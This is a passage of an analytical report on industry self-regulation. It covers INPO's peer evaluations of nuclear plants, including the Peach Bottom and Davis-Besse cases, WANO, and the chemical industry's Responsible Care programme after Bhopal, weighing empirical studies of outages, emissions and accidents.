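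By October 1986 the plant's rating had improved slightly, to a 4. The NRC was unhappy too, and in November its chairman met Everett privately. Around the same time the company hired six engineers from General Electric and put them on the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers reported what they saw to the company's management, without result, and then went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty.

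INPO formed its five-member industry panel only after this, in April, at Everett's request. In June and again in September, the panel told senior managers that they were not accepting headquarters' share of the blame. In August the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly reviewing it with the panel. Pate then told the directors' committee that the company's basic approach to running reactors had not changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last. In September INPO rated the plant 5 again. When its team presented further findings in October, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

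In December INPO asked to see the company's internal investigation. Austin resisted at first but then agreed. It consisted of about seven inches of interview notes, which nobody had summarized. Witnesses described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one time when everyone there was asleep. Pate wrote to the directors that the company had removed shift staff and the plant manager, but that apparently nobody at headquarters had faced consequences. He asked for copies of the letter to go to every director, the plant's co-owners, NEIL and the heads of the NRC.

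Everett and other top managers then left. His successor, Joseph Paquette, appeared before the NRC to report on the work needed to restart the plant. The agency also gave the company the largest fine it had ever imposed on a utility (NRC, 1988).

INPO had correctly identified the problems 27 months before the shutdown, but private pressure on the chief executive had not fixed them. The contractors exposed the sleeping operators, and the regulator closed the plant. INPO's influence was clearer after the shutdown, when it kept pressing the directors to look beyond the control room to headquarters. The NRC's commissioners had also applied pressure, rejecting the company's attempt to blame the plant at a public meeting in September 1987. The case suggests that peer pressure can reach executives whom a shutdown order leaves in place, but it is poor evidence that peer pressure works without a regulator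 or that pressure from insurers works. The company had told INPO in November 1984 to send its evaluations to the insurer, NEIL, but Pate's chronology of 31 events includes no action by NEIL.

### Why the evaluations are secret

INPO at first sent its evaluation reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame poor performers. Rees read dozens of them and found them strikingly restrained and diplomatic. He concluded that the evaluators were "pulling their punches" because chief executives, on whom INPO depended, were nervous about how such reports might affect them. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. Taylor and Wolak report that Ellis later testified that this led to more candid discussion.

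The Peach Bottom papers partly support his claim. Pate's confidential letters are blunt, and he probably would not have written to the whole industry about a "lethargic and defensive corporate organization". But some judgements were too delicate even for INPO's confidential evaluation reports. In January 1985 INPO told the company that it kept subjective comments out of these reports, and it put its warning about managers' unwillingness to enforce standards in a separate note. INPO's teams still often give such comments to the chief executive at the closing meeting.

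Members also agree not to use INPO's information for commercial advantage and to avoid bringing its documents into lawsuits. These commitments address two of the main fears that stop competitors from sharing safety information.

The drawback is that other utilities cannot read in detail what went wrong at a badly run plant. They see its rating and any lessons INPO draws in its event reports. INPO does not give even the rating to people who live near the plant, and researchers cannot compare the ratings with what happened later.

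Secrecy also means that much depends on the chief executive, who may be part of the problem. In Pate's chronology, INPO first briefed Philadelphia Electric's directors in August 1987, more than two and a half years after its first warning to Everett and five months after the shutdown. INPO's current policy allows it to take a dispute to a member's board, and INPO also briefs boards on their plants' performance at the member's invitation.

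## What nuclear self-policing achieved, missed and did to federal regulation

American nuclear plants became much more reliable after the utilities founded INPO, and none has had a major accident since Three Mile Island. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the federal regulator, the NRC, tightened its own oversight at the same time.

The lack of severe accidents is weaker evidence of improved safety than it looks. In 1985, an NRC commissioner said the agency put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50%, according to *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a 1996 report by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight. If plants had never become safer, they would still have had roughly a one in four chance of reaching 2026 without a severe accident. Researchers have therefore studied less serious events, which happen often enough to count.

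### The risk of an unplanned outage

*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) is the most careful study. It examines how likely a running reactor was to shut down unexpectedly, using 5,349 periods of running between 1976 and 1991. These came from the 47 American reactors of more than 200 megawatts that were in commercial operation before 1976. More than 70% of the unexpected shutdowns began with a scram, in which control rods drop rapidly into the core to stop the reaction. A scram protects the reactor, but at high power it also puts extreme stress on the equipment, so a second failure may follow.

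Counts of outages per year can mislead because a reactor that spends half the year under repair can't trip during that half, and reactors trip more often just after a restart. David and colleagues instead estimated the risk of an outage at each point in a run, given that the reactor had kept running until then. They adjusted for the time since refuelling, the length of the previous outage and whether the reactor was in its first year.

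Compared with 1976–79, the average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 and 49% lower in 1986–91. The share of unplanned outages that began with a scram also fell, from 72% to 62%, so scrams probably declined faster than outages. Most of the improvement came at the worst reactors. Twelve of the 15 reactors with the highest initial risk made statistically significant improvements, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest.

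David and colleagues think safety reforms may well have played a major role in the improvement. Reactors normally improve as their staff gain experience, but the improvement slows after about a decade. In this case it sped up, at about the time when large training and maintenance programmes would have started to show results. The industry had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988. The regulator and INPO would also have concentrated on the worst reactors, where risk fell most.

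Chance could explain part of that last pattern, since reactors that had bad luck in the late 1970s would tend to do better later. David and colleagues call this highly implausible because the best reactors stayed stable. They may be a little too confident. The only three reactors whose estimated risk was higher at the end than at the start were all among the six that had started lowest, as chance would tend to produce. But none of the three increases was statistically significant, and such luck would not halve the average for the whole group.

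A low risk of outages doesn't guarantee safety. Before the accident, the reactor with the lowest outage risk in the sample was Three Mile Island's other unit, which had the same valve flaw as the one that melted. INPO spent years trying to change Peach Bottom's managers, but in 1986–91 the plant's two reactors had the third and fourth highest outage risks of the 46 still in the comparison, although those figures mix runs from before and after the 1987 shutdown.

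### Output and INPO's own index

Taylor and Wolak report that the average capacity factor of American reactors rose from under 50% in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010. The capacity factor is the electricity a reactor produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. They also cite an index that INPO compiles from measures such as capacity factors, unplanned losses of output and scrams (emergency shutdowns) per 7,000 hours of operation. The average score on this index almost doubled between 1995 and 2004.

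These figures are weaker evidence about safety than the outage study. A utility can raise its capacity factor by maintaining its equipment better, but also by putting off an inspection that would require a shutdown. INPO's index includes the capacity factor, so it has some of the same weakness.

Still, what makes a nuclear plant safer often also makes it more profitable. At the 27 reactors where the outage risk fell significantly, David and colleagues estimated that the improvement saved $48 million a year in replacement power. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), INPO executive Jeff Place says that recovering from even a very simple scram now costs roughly $10 million. Utilities therefore had a reason to follow much of INPO's advice even if they cared only about money.

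### Why nobody can isolate INPO's share

Federal regulation is the main rival explanation. In the year after the accident, the NRC introduced an action plan that required better control rooms and more training. The agency also inspected plants more often, made utilities report more events, and in the late 1980s kept several plants shut for years. The abstract of the outage study credits "NRC-led efforts" and doesn't mention INPO.

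Other evidence also suggests that federal scrutiny matters. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) compares reactors by how long they spent under review for an operating licence. A 1% longer review was associated with 0.4% fewer reportable safety events per month once the reactor was running. At that rate, doubling the review time would mean about a quarter fewer events. Reactors with long reviews may have differed in other ways, though the result holds up under many statistical controls. The difference is hard to attribute to INPO, because all the utilities belonged to it.

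Ownership also changed. According to Taylor and Wolak, the number of companies operating nuclear plants fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 in about 2012, as experienced operators took over plants from companies that had only one or two. Some states began to pay utilities more if their reactors ran more. In 1988, for example, California set a fixed price for power from Diablo Canyon, well above the plant's running costs. From the late 1990s, many reactors sold their power in competitive markets, so owners lost revenue whenever a reactor was offline.

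Davis and Wolfram (2012) found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% rise in operating performance, mostly because outages became shorter. The effect on safety is less clear. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared reactors that utilities sold to independent power companies with reactors they kept, and found that safety improved after a sale. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai corrected what they saw as errors in Hausman's data and methods and found a much smaller effect, which disappeared when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*.

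Sales and competitive markets came too late to explain the fall in outage risk by 1991. The remaining explanations are the NRC, INPO, early price incentives and ordinary learning. The rise in INPO's index between 1995 and 2004 is poor evidence of INPO's effect because it coincided with mergers, sales and new markets.

Even for the earlier period, researchers have no comparison group. Hausman could compare reactors that changed owners with reactors that didn't, but every nuclear utility had joined INPO by the end of 1980. The NRC's reforms began at almost the same time, covered the same reactors and had some of the same stated aims, including fewer scrams. Camacho cites a 1998 model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which INPO reduced unexpected shutdowns, but anyone building such a model has to assume what utilities would have done without INPO. It may be impossible in principle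 to separate the two bodies' effects, because members take INPO more seriously when the NRC can shut down their reactors.

One finding does suggest that INPO was right to focus on management. David and colleagues found no significant differences in outage risk within ten of eleven groups of reactors that shared a site and an owner, while similar reactors under different owners often differed widely. Management quality probably explains much of this pattern, and INPO's evaluators examine management more closely than federal inspectors do.

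### Davis-Besse, 2002

Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant where a valve had stuck open much as one later did at Three Mile Island, came close to disaster in 2002. On 5 March, during a refuelling shutdown, workers were repairing one of the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped to one side. They found that acid had eaten through more than six and a half inches of steel beside it. Only a thin stainless steel liner still held in the cooling water, and it was not designed to withstand the pressure. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report by Congress's investigative office, called this the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

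Cooling water, which contains boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction, had been leaking through a crack in the nozzle. The regulator's own review, the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, concluded that the damage was preventable. The NRC and the industry had recognised the danger about ten years earlier. In 1993 an association of utilities with the same make of reactor assured the NRC that routine inspections would find a leak long before it did serious harm. The NRC largely agreed, and the association never checked whether its members did the inspections properly.

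Staff at Davis-Besse inspected the reactor lid through small holes and could see only 50–60% of it. Engineers proposed larger openings in 1990 and 1994, but managers cancelled the first request and postponed the second at least 11 times. In 2000, a video inspection showed "mountains" of boric acid on the lid. Workers washed some of it off, then restarted the reactor with the rest in place, partly to keep to the schedule. The plant's own auditors praised the "aggressive cleaning" without having looked at the lid or the videotapes.

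The plant's staff already knew what such deposits could mean. In 1998 boric acid had dissolved nuts on one of the plant's valves, one nut completely. A Davis-Besse engineer presented the lessons to an industry workshop in May 2001, including that reddish-brown deposits were a sign of major corrosion. Such deposits had been found on the plant's own reactor a year earlier, but the company had not applied the lesson there.

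The NRC missed the damage too. Its inspector at the plant learned of the deposits in 2000 but did not follow up or tell his supervisor. Officials considered Davis-Besse a "good performer" and were busy with plants that looked worse. Paul Gunter told Congress on behalf of an anti-nuclear group that when the hole was found, the plant had no inspection finding or performance indicator worse than "green", the mildest grade (*Summary of Testimony of Paul Gunter*, 2006).

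In late 2001, after other plants had found dangerous cracks, the NRC asked vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down, but the agency let it run until 16 February. GAO wrote that the process behind this decision lacked credibility. The NRC (2004) pointed out in its reply that FirstEnergy's information did not match what the task force later found. With accurate information, the agency might have discovered the damage a few months sooner.

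### What INPO had said about the plant

INPO keeps its evaluations secret, so outsiders don't know what it told Davis-Besse's managers in the years just before 2002, but an older evaluation became public. In December 1993 Public Citizen, a consumer group, compared INPO's findings at 56 nuclear facilities with the NRC's. Ivan Selin, then the NRC's chairman, sent a senator a detailed reply about Davis-Besse in April 1994.

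INPO's evaluation of January 1993 contained five findings:

- Control-room crews had weaknesses in teamwork during simulated emergencies.
- The plant reported equipment failures to INPO's database late or not at all.
- It had not reliably established how accurately it measured workers' radiation doses.
- Many radiation technicians did not know the lessons of past overexposures elsewhere.
- The plant did not test radiation workers' practical skills well enough.

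None of these concerned boric acid. INPO thought none of them serious enough for the executive summary, which mentioned only the plant's strengths.

This does not prove that INPO's evaluators overlooked the corrosion, because the task force traces visible signs of it only to 1996. But if INPO kept to its usual schedule of a visit about every two years, its teams went to Davis-Besse about three times between 1996 and 2002. They either missed the problem or raised it and the plant didn't fix it, and in both cases the scheme failed. The task force mentions "third-party reviews" that noted the plant's long history of leaks without connecting the signs, but it does not name the reviewers in that passage.

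After the discovery, INPO sent utilities a confidential report on the case, which someone leaked to the press in November 2002. Ideastream Public Media (2002), an Ohio broadcaster, asked the NRC whether it would require better leak detectors. An official replied that the agency would have to weigh the costs and benefits unless public safety made the detectors necessary. NRC officials suggested that INPO might push for them instead.

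### How the NRC uses INPO's work

The NRC relies on INPO most heavily for training. In 1982 Congress told the agency to set standards for training nuclear plant staff. The NRC responded in 1985 with a policy statement, not a binding rule, that relied on INPO's accreditation programme. Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that Congress had demanded mandatory requirements. The NRC issued a rule in 1993, after self-regulation had helped to delay it for eight years. INPO accreditation became the normal way to comply with the rule, and the NRC still accepts it.

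The two bodies also have written agreements on how to share information and avoid duplicating work. According to Selin's letter, in the early 1990s the NRC's inspector at each plant had to read INPO's evaluation when the utility received it, and a more senior official had to read it on a later visit. Staff were not normally supposed to cite INPO's findings or follow them up unless the findings revealed a significant safety issue. This protected the candour of the evaluations but left little trace of INPO's findings in the public record. At Davis-Besse the senior official had not read the 1993 evaluation, and the NRC found similar lapses at other sites.

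Public Citizen argued that three of INPO's five findings at Davis-Besse were missing from the NRC's assessment and that the other two contradicted it. Selin accepted that the three were missing but denied any real conflict. INPO's report came from a single intensive visit of about two weeks, whereas the NRC's summarised 12 to 24 months of inspections. INPO also judged plants against rising standards of excellence. Selin concluded that INPO's efforts "complemented" the NRC's.

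In 1996, POGO charged more broadly that the NRC had abdicated its responsibilities. It quoted an NRC official who wrote in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". POGO counted 62 high-priority safety issues affecting many reactors since 1984, and found that the NRC had closed 33 of them without requiring any change. It also found 389 high-priority improvements that utilities said they had made but the NRC had not verified.

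The unverified improvements are more troubling, because an agency can't know that a repair works if it has only the owner's word, whereas it may have good reasons to study a hazard and decide against a new rule. POGO's figures show that the regulator trusted utilities a great deal, but not that INPO caused this. An agency short of staff or under political pressure might have done the same without INPO.

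Scott Morris, a former NRC official who now advises the industry, told Camacho that the agency had "delegated some of its regulatory authority, so to speak" to INPO in training. He also described the two as "not duplicative" but "complementary". Both statements can be true, because INPO does training work that the NRC would otherwise have to do, while its plant evaluations add a stricter inspection to the NRC's own. The additional inspection is valuable as long as the two organizations can catch each other's mistakes. At Davis-Besse, the NRC and the industry had both assumed that the plant's own inspections would find any leak.

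### Fewer inspections and new companies in 2026

In April 2026, Camacho reported that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, was citing the industry's strong safety culture as a reason to inspect power plants less. The White House had directed the NRC to change, and the agency was moving resources from oversight to licensing. Nieh called INPO's assessments "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

At the same time, several start-ups with new reactor designs were holding back from joining INPO. The Department of Energy had chosen nine companies for a pilot programme that aimed to have reactors running by 4 July. Only one, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join as early as 2026. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy would not commit to joining but did not rule it out. An adviser to Aalo said it was too early to adopt INPO's framework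 before the NRC decided how to oversee very small commercial reactors.

The start-ups' reluctance is understandable, because INPO designed its methods for large conventional plants with hundreds of staff, and a company that has never run a reactor has not yet seen the savings from fewer shutdowns. Some of the new industry had still engaged with INPO. Its supplier programme had 11 members, including TerraPower and X-energy, and it had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies.

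But some of the start-ups plan to own and run their reactors, and nobody has given them the ultimatum that utilities faced in 1979. An accident at one of their reactors could still turn the public against every nuclear plant. Camacho writes that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. This may eventually push newcomers to join INPO, though the article gives no example.

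Nieh's argument is strongest for existing plants, where INPO has decades of experience. Even there, INPO may work well partly because the NRC stands behind it, so cutting back the NRC's role on the strength of INPO's success could undermine that success. The argument has little force for companies outside INPO, because peer evaluation can't replace inspections at plants that no peers visit.

### Peer evaluation across borders

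Operators in other countries have tried peer evaluation without a common regulator behind it. In 1989, three years after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, nuclear operators from around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. It had a coordinating office in London and regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. INPO runs the Atlanta centre.

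A WANO review resembles an INPO evaluation, but a regional centre assembles the team, usually with people from several countries. An engineer from a French plant may notice habits that staff at a Japanese plant have long taken for granted, and she can take good ideas home.

For its first two decades, WANO was much weaker than INPO. At first it reviewed plants at their operators' request, and even after reviews became routine, a plant might wait about six years for the next one. WANO did not grade plants, so it could not embarrass operators into improving, as INPO does. Its regional centres applied different standards. Some members were state-owned companies in countries with weak regulators, and WANO had no government authority to turn to if they ignored its advice. Its reviews also focused on how people ran a plant and mostly did not question the plant's design.

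This last gap mattered at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out its emergency power, and three reactors melted down. Even good operators would have struggled, because the plant's defences against the sea were too low. The accident also showed that the industry's shared fate crosses national borders. Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power, and in the United States, Camacho notes, the accident halted what many had expected to be a nuclear revival.

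That October, WANO's members agreed to add emergency planning, severe accident management, spent fuel storage and some aspects of plant design to the reviews. They also agreed to shorten the interval between reviews to four years and to review companies' headquarters, where managers make many decisions about money and staffing. WANO later began to grade plants, which brought it closer to INPO's model.

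It still has no international regulator to back it, and its reports remain confidential. Both limits may matter more as nuclear power spreads. Blandford and May's *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* points out that many developing countries were planning rapid expansion even after Fukushima. Where the national regulator is new and inexperienced, a visit from a team of peers may be the most demanding inspection a plant receives, but the operator can decide for itself what to do about the findings.

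## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme after Bhopal

On 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, after water entered a storage tank and set off a runaway reaction. The gas killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people and injured many thousands more, according to Barnett and King, who call it the deadliest industrial accident on record.

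Warren Anderson, Union Carbide's chairman, said, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." He had an obvious motive for saying so, but insurers seemed to agree. One broker said Bhopal had given underwriters an excuse to turn companies away, and they were wary even of chemical operations that posed no danger to the public.

The industry was already losing the public's trust. King and Lenox report that between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%, and the share with an unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. Bhopal was only one cause, as Americans were also arguing about toxic waste dumps in those years. The industry's own polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

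In response to Bhopal, a society of engineers set up a centre to spread technical knowledge about preventing disasters, and the main trade association adopted a programme meant to improve its members' conduct and reputation.

### The Center for Chemical Process Safety

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers, a professional society, founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety in 1985. Companies pay to belong, and their engineers sit on the committees that write its technical guidelines. The first, published the same year, explained how to find the hazards in a chemical process.

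One widely used method is the hazard and operability study. A team goes through the plant's drawings section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, the flow stopped or reversed, the temperature rose, or the wrong substance got in. For each case, the team notes the possible causes, the likely result and the existing safeguards, and recommends changes where the safeguards look too weak. A team studying a tank of methyl isocyanate would have to ask what happens if water gets in, as it did at Bhopal.

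The centre also publishes the *Process Safety Beacon*, a one-page monthly bulletin for plant workers that describes an accident and how to avoid a similar one. It runs a shared database to which participating companies contribute de-identified reports of accidents and near misses.

Unlike INPO, the centre does not inspect or grade its members. A company has little to gain from joining and then ignoring its advice, because few people outside the industry have heard of the centre. Its effect on safety is hard to measure because anyone can buy its books, so researchers have no comparison group of companies that its guidance did not reach. Its clearest influence is on the federal safety rules of the 1990s.

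### Six codes and no inspectors

Responsible Care began in Canada in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), launched its version in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. Its approximately 180 members made most of the industry's output by volume.

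Members had to accept ten guiding principles and six codes. The codes covered relations with local communities, pollution, process safety, employees' health and safety, distribution, and customers' handling of products. They required companies to carry out certain activities but mostly didn't specify results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

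Every year each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that at first companies had no deadline for putting the codes into practice, and only a consultant who added up the figures knew how any one company was doing. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". INPO, by contrast, sent its own inspectors and could report an uncooperative member to the federal regulator.

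In *Policing Pollution*, a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, Gunningham (1994) found that companies had an incentive to leave the work to others, and argued against relying on self-regulation alone.

Companies varied in how seriously they took the codes, largely because of their managers. Nash describes a study based on interviews with staff at 16 mid-sized member companies. Some had done little more than write down what they already did, and some used the programme mainly for publicity. At others, senior managers had put significant money and staff into it. Nearly all 16 had involved employees more in local community relations and had begun to demand more of their distributors. All had started to audit the carriers that moved their chemicals, and a handful had dropped distributors that fell short. The programme apparently changed how companies dealt with outsiders more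 reliably than how they ran their own plants.

### Who joined

Because companies chose whether to join, a simple comparison of members with non-members can mislead. The programme would look worse than it was if companies with stubborn pollution problems joined to get help, and better than it was if the most careful companies joined.

King and Lenox found that heavy polluters were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, but they studied only one programme in one industry. Lenox and Nash compared four trade associations' programmes, using data on more than 4,000 companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to the summary in Lenox's *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003), heavier polluters tended to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner companies tended to join another. The programmes that did not attract heavy polluters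 had a history of expelling members who did not comply.

This fits the theory of adverse selection, but four programmes are too few to show that expulsion caused the difference. The industries also differed in their customers, their hazards and the other benefits of belonging to the association. Lenox presents the explanation as speculation.

The chemical distributors' association at least shows that a trade association can expel members without breaking up. In 1995 it expelled three companies for refusing to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier, and it later expelled nine more for refusing on-site audits. Distributors had a commercial reason to accept outside audits. Responsible Care required the manufacturers that supplied them to check on them, and many distributors were tired of undergoing a different inspection for each supplier, so a single outside audit saved them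 trouble. Manufacturers had mostly not faced the same pressure from their customers, although Ford and General Motors began to demand environmental certification from their direct suppliers in 1999.

### Members' emissions

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic chemical releases that companies must report to the federal government. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a relatively harmless one. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

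The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. But in the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to similar plants. After 1990, non-members began improving faster, while members continued at about the same rate as before.

However, members were larger than non-members and concentrated in dirtier parts of the industry. King and Lenox therefore ran a second test that compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. This removes any lasting difference between companies, but it relies on the few companies that changed status. Membership grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996. In this test the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. King and Lenox also note that members may have reported their emissions more fully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier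 than they were. Their study gives good reason to doubt that the programme sped up members' progress, but only weak evidence that it slowed that progress.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve the selection problem with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They looked for something that would make a company more likely to join but would not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has less extra work if it joins Responsible Care, so it is more likely to join, and all its plants join with it. But the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution at its plant in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana get cleaner when their owners join for such reasons, the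 programme probably caused the improvement.

They found that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year.

The size of this effect is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, used a smaller sample and measured air pollution per employee. A simple comparison suggested that members' plants polluted about 20% more than expected. Correcting for selection reduced the gap to between 3% and 5%, which was no longer statistically significant. The main estimate was consistent with anything from a 2% reduction in pollution to a 12% increase. The draft also suggests that the dirtiest plants in the programme may have improved somewhat while cleaner ones got worse.

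The method has weaknesses too. It assumes that a company does not carry cleaner technology from one plant to another, but a company that has solved a problem in New Jersey might well use the solution in Louisiana. The draft also used a company's membership in the previous year to help predict its current membership. Previous membership is an excellent predictor, but whatever made the company join may still have been affecting its pollution a year later.

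The two research teams handled the selection problem differently, but neither found that the programme cut members' emissions on average. Both relied on companies' own reports of their emissions.

### Members' accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership cut the likelihood of serious accidents by about 70%. They studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies, again from 1988 to 2001. They counted an accident as serious if the company had to report it to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which meant that at least one person died or at least three were hospitalised (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*).

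To correct for selection, the study used the pressure that regulators put on companies over pollution. Companies under this pressure were more likely to join Responsible Care, and the method assumes that the pressure did not itself make explosions less likely. That assumption is debatable, because a company that replaces old valves and pipes to reduce its emissions may also prevent an explosion. The estimate of the programme's effect would then include safety improvements that came from pollution rules.

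A 70% reduction is also surprisingly large for a programme that had no compulsory outside inspections at the time. Serious accidents are rare at any one plant, so a few more or fewer can change the estimate a lot. The study is reasonable evidence that members became safer, but weaker evidence for the exact figure.

The results on emissions and accidents are compatible. An explosion is visible and expensive for the company. Barnett and King found that the share price of a company responsible for an accident fell by about 1.4% when it injured a typical number of employees, and by another 2.6 percentage points if someone died. Routine emissions rarely cost a company that much, because they are mostly legal and outsiders find them hard to judge. A company with limited money and staff would therefore have good reason to take the process-safety code more seriously than the pollution code.

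Managers could also learn more from one another about preventing accidents than about cutting emissions. A company that had never had a particular kind of explosion could learn from one that had, and acting on the lesson would often save it money. But it probably already knew how to cut its emissions further and was reluctant to pay for it, and sharing information does little to change that.

### Investors' reactions

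Barnett and King studied share prices and found that investors worried less about other companies' accidents after Responsible Care began. Before the programme, an accident at a member of the trade association lowered other chemical companies' share prices by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member did. This extra loss disappeared after the programme began.

Members were no better protected than non-members from other companies' accidents. The programme reduced the harm that members' accidents did to everyone else, so non-members received the same benefit without paying for it. The large companies may have accepted this because so much of the industry's reputation depended on them.

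Barnett and King think the programme worked by making companies more open. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager said he had lost his old fears about it and that the company's openness mattered to him. But Barnett and King did not measure how much any company told the public.

The evidence from before Bhopal is thin because only about 4% of the observations, probably about four of the 92 accidents, come from that period. There is more data on the later fall in investors' concern, but fading memories of Bhopal could also explain it. Barnett and King tested for this and found that the time since the disaster did not significantly improve their explanation. The comparison between accidents at members and at non-members is more convincing, because fading memories should have affected both.

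If members were having fewer serious accidents, investors were partly right to feel reassured. But they may also have been responding to good publicity, and we cannot separate the two explanations using share prices.

### Outside auditors

The association tightened the programme gradually. In 1994 it introduced an optional review by a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team checked whether a company had, for instance, a written plan for a chemical spill on the road, but not whether the plan would work. By July 2000 about half the members had had a review. Each company owned its report and could keep it private.

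In 1996 the association told members to implement all the codes by the end of 1999, and began reporting the slowest companies to a committee of its board. Board members and staff then contacted those companies, some of which reportedly resigned under the pressure. In June 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on some measures and show the ranking to the whole membership, much as the chief executives of INPO's member companies see one another's grades.

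Larger changes came after King and Lenox published their results. By October 2002 the association had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, its representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from independent auditors. The association also began publishing members' performance data and set up a disciplinary process that could end in expulsion. King, writing for the Tuck School of Business, says that the industry at first resisted the findings but then responded constructively, and that, according to a federal report, the research contributed directly to the reform.

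These changes addressed the most obvious weaknesses. A chief executive's signature was no longer enough, and a company that ignored the programme could lose its membership. But certification mainly shows that a company has a system for managing risks and follows it, and a plant with such a system can still pollute more than its neighbours.

The association also abolished its Public Advisory Panel in 2000 and the panel's successor in 2006, according to The Online Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics*, a critical personal account. This removed one of the ways outsiders could influence the programme. Unlike an auditor checking whether a company meets the programme's requirements, an advisory panel can question whether those requirements are the right ones.

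King wrote that his more recent research seemed to suggest the reforms had worked, but neither of his two examples shows this. The first, a 2005 article, found that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced their toxic waste. It came out in the year certification became compulsory, too early to measure the effect of certification. The second is the finding that the programme had raised chemical companies' share prices, but Barnett and King's evidence for that ends in 2000.

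A fair test has to compare members' plants with others both before and after 2005. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* makes this comparison for accidents, using data on 1,460 plants owned by 956 companies from 1995 to 2010. It can show whether members' records changed relative to other companies', but it cannot easily separate the effect of the auditors from the effects of the new management system, the security programme and the published data, because the same companies adopted all of them within a few years. The case for outside audits therefore still rests more on the failures of the earlier programme than on proof that the reformed one made plants safer.

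### What Congress required

Responsible Care was partly an attempt to avoid regulation. A writer in Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, mentions the view that it began as a defensive move to head off "an avalanche of regulation". Michael Givel, a researcher, draws on the trade association's internal documents to call it a publicity effort with the same aim. If that was the aim, it largely failed, because the main laws were passed anyway.

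| Year | Voluntary step | Legal step |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Center for Chemical Process Safety; the trade association's community awareness programme | |
| 1986 | | Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act |
| 1988–89 | Launch and ratification of Responsible Care | |
| 1990 | | Clean Air Act amendments |
| 1992 | | OSHA's process-safety rule |
| 1996 | Deadline set for members to adopt all the codes | The Environmental Protection Agency's accident-prevention rule |
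| 2005 | Compulsory outside certification | |

The 1986 act requires companies to tell local emergency planners and fire departments which hazardous chemicals they keep, and to report dangerous releases immediately. It partly followed the example of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which in 1985 had begun encouraging plants to prepare for emergencies with local officials. The act set up local committees to do similar work everywhere. The association's *Responsible Care* codes later expanded the voluntary scheme to cover health and the environment.

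The act also required plants to publish their toxic releases every year, which went well beyond what the industry had volunteered. King and Lenox, and later Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, used these figures to judge Responsible Care. Without the law, the public would have had only the companies' assessments of their own progress.

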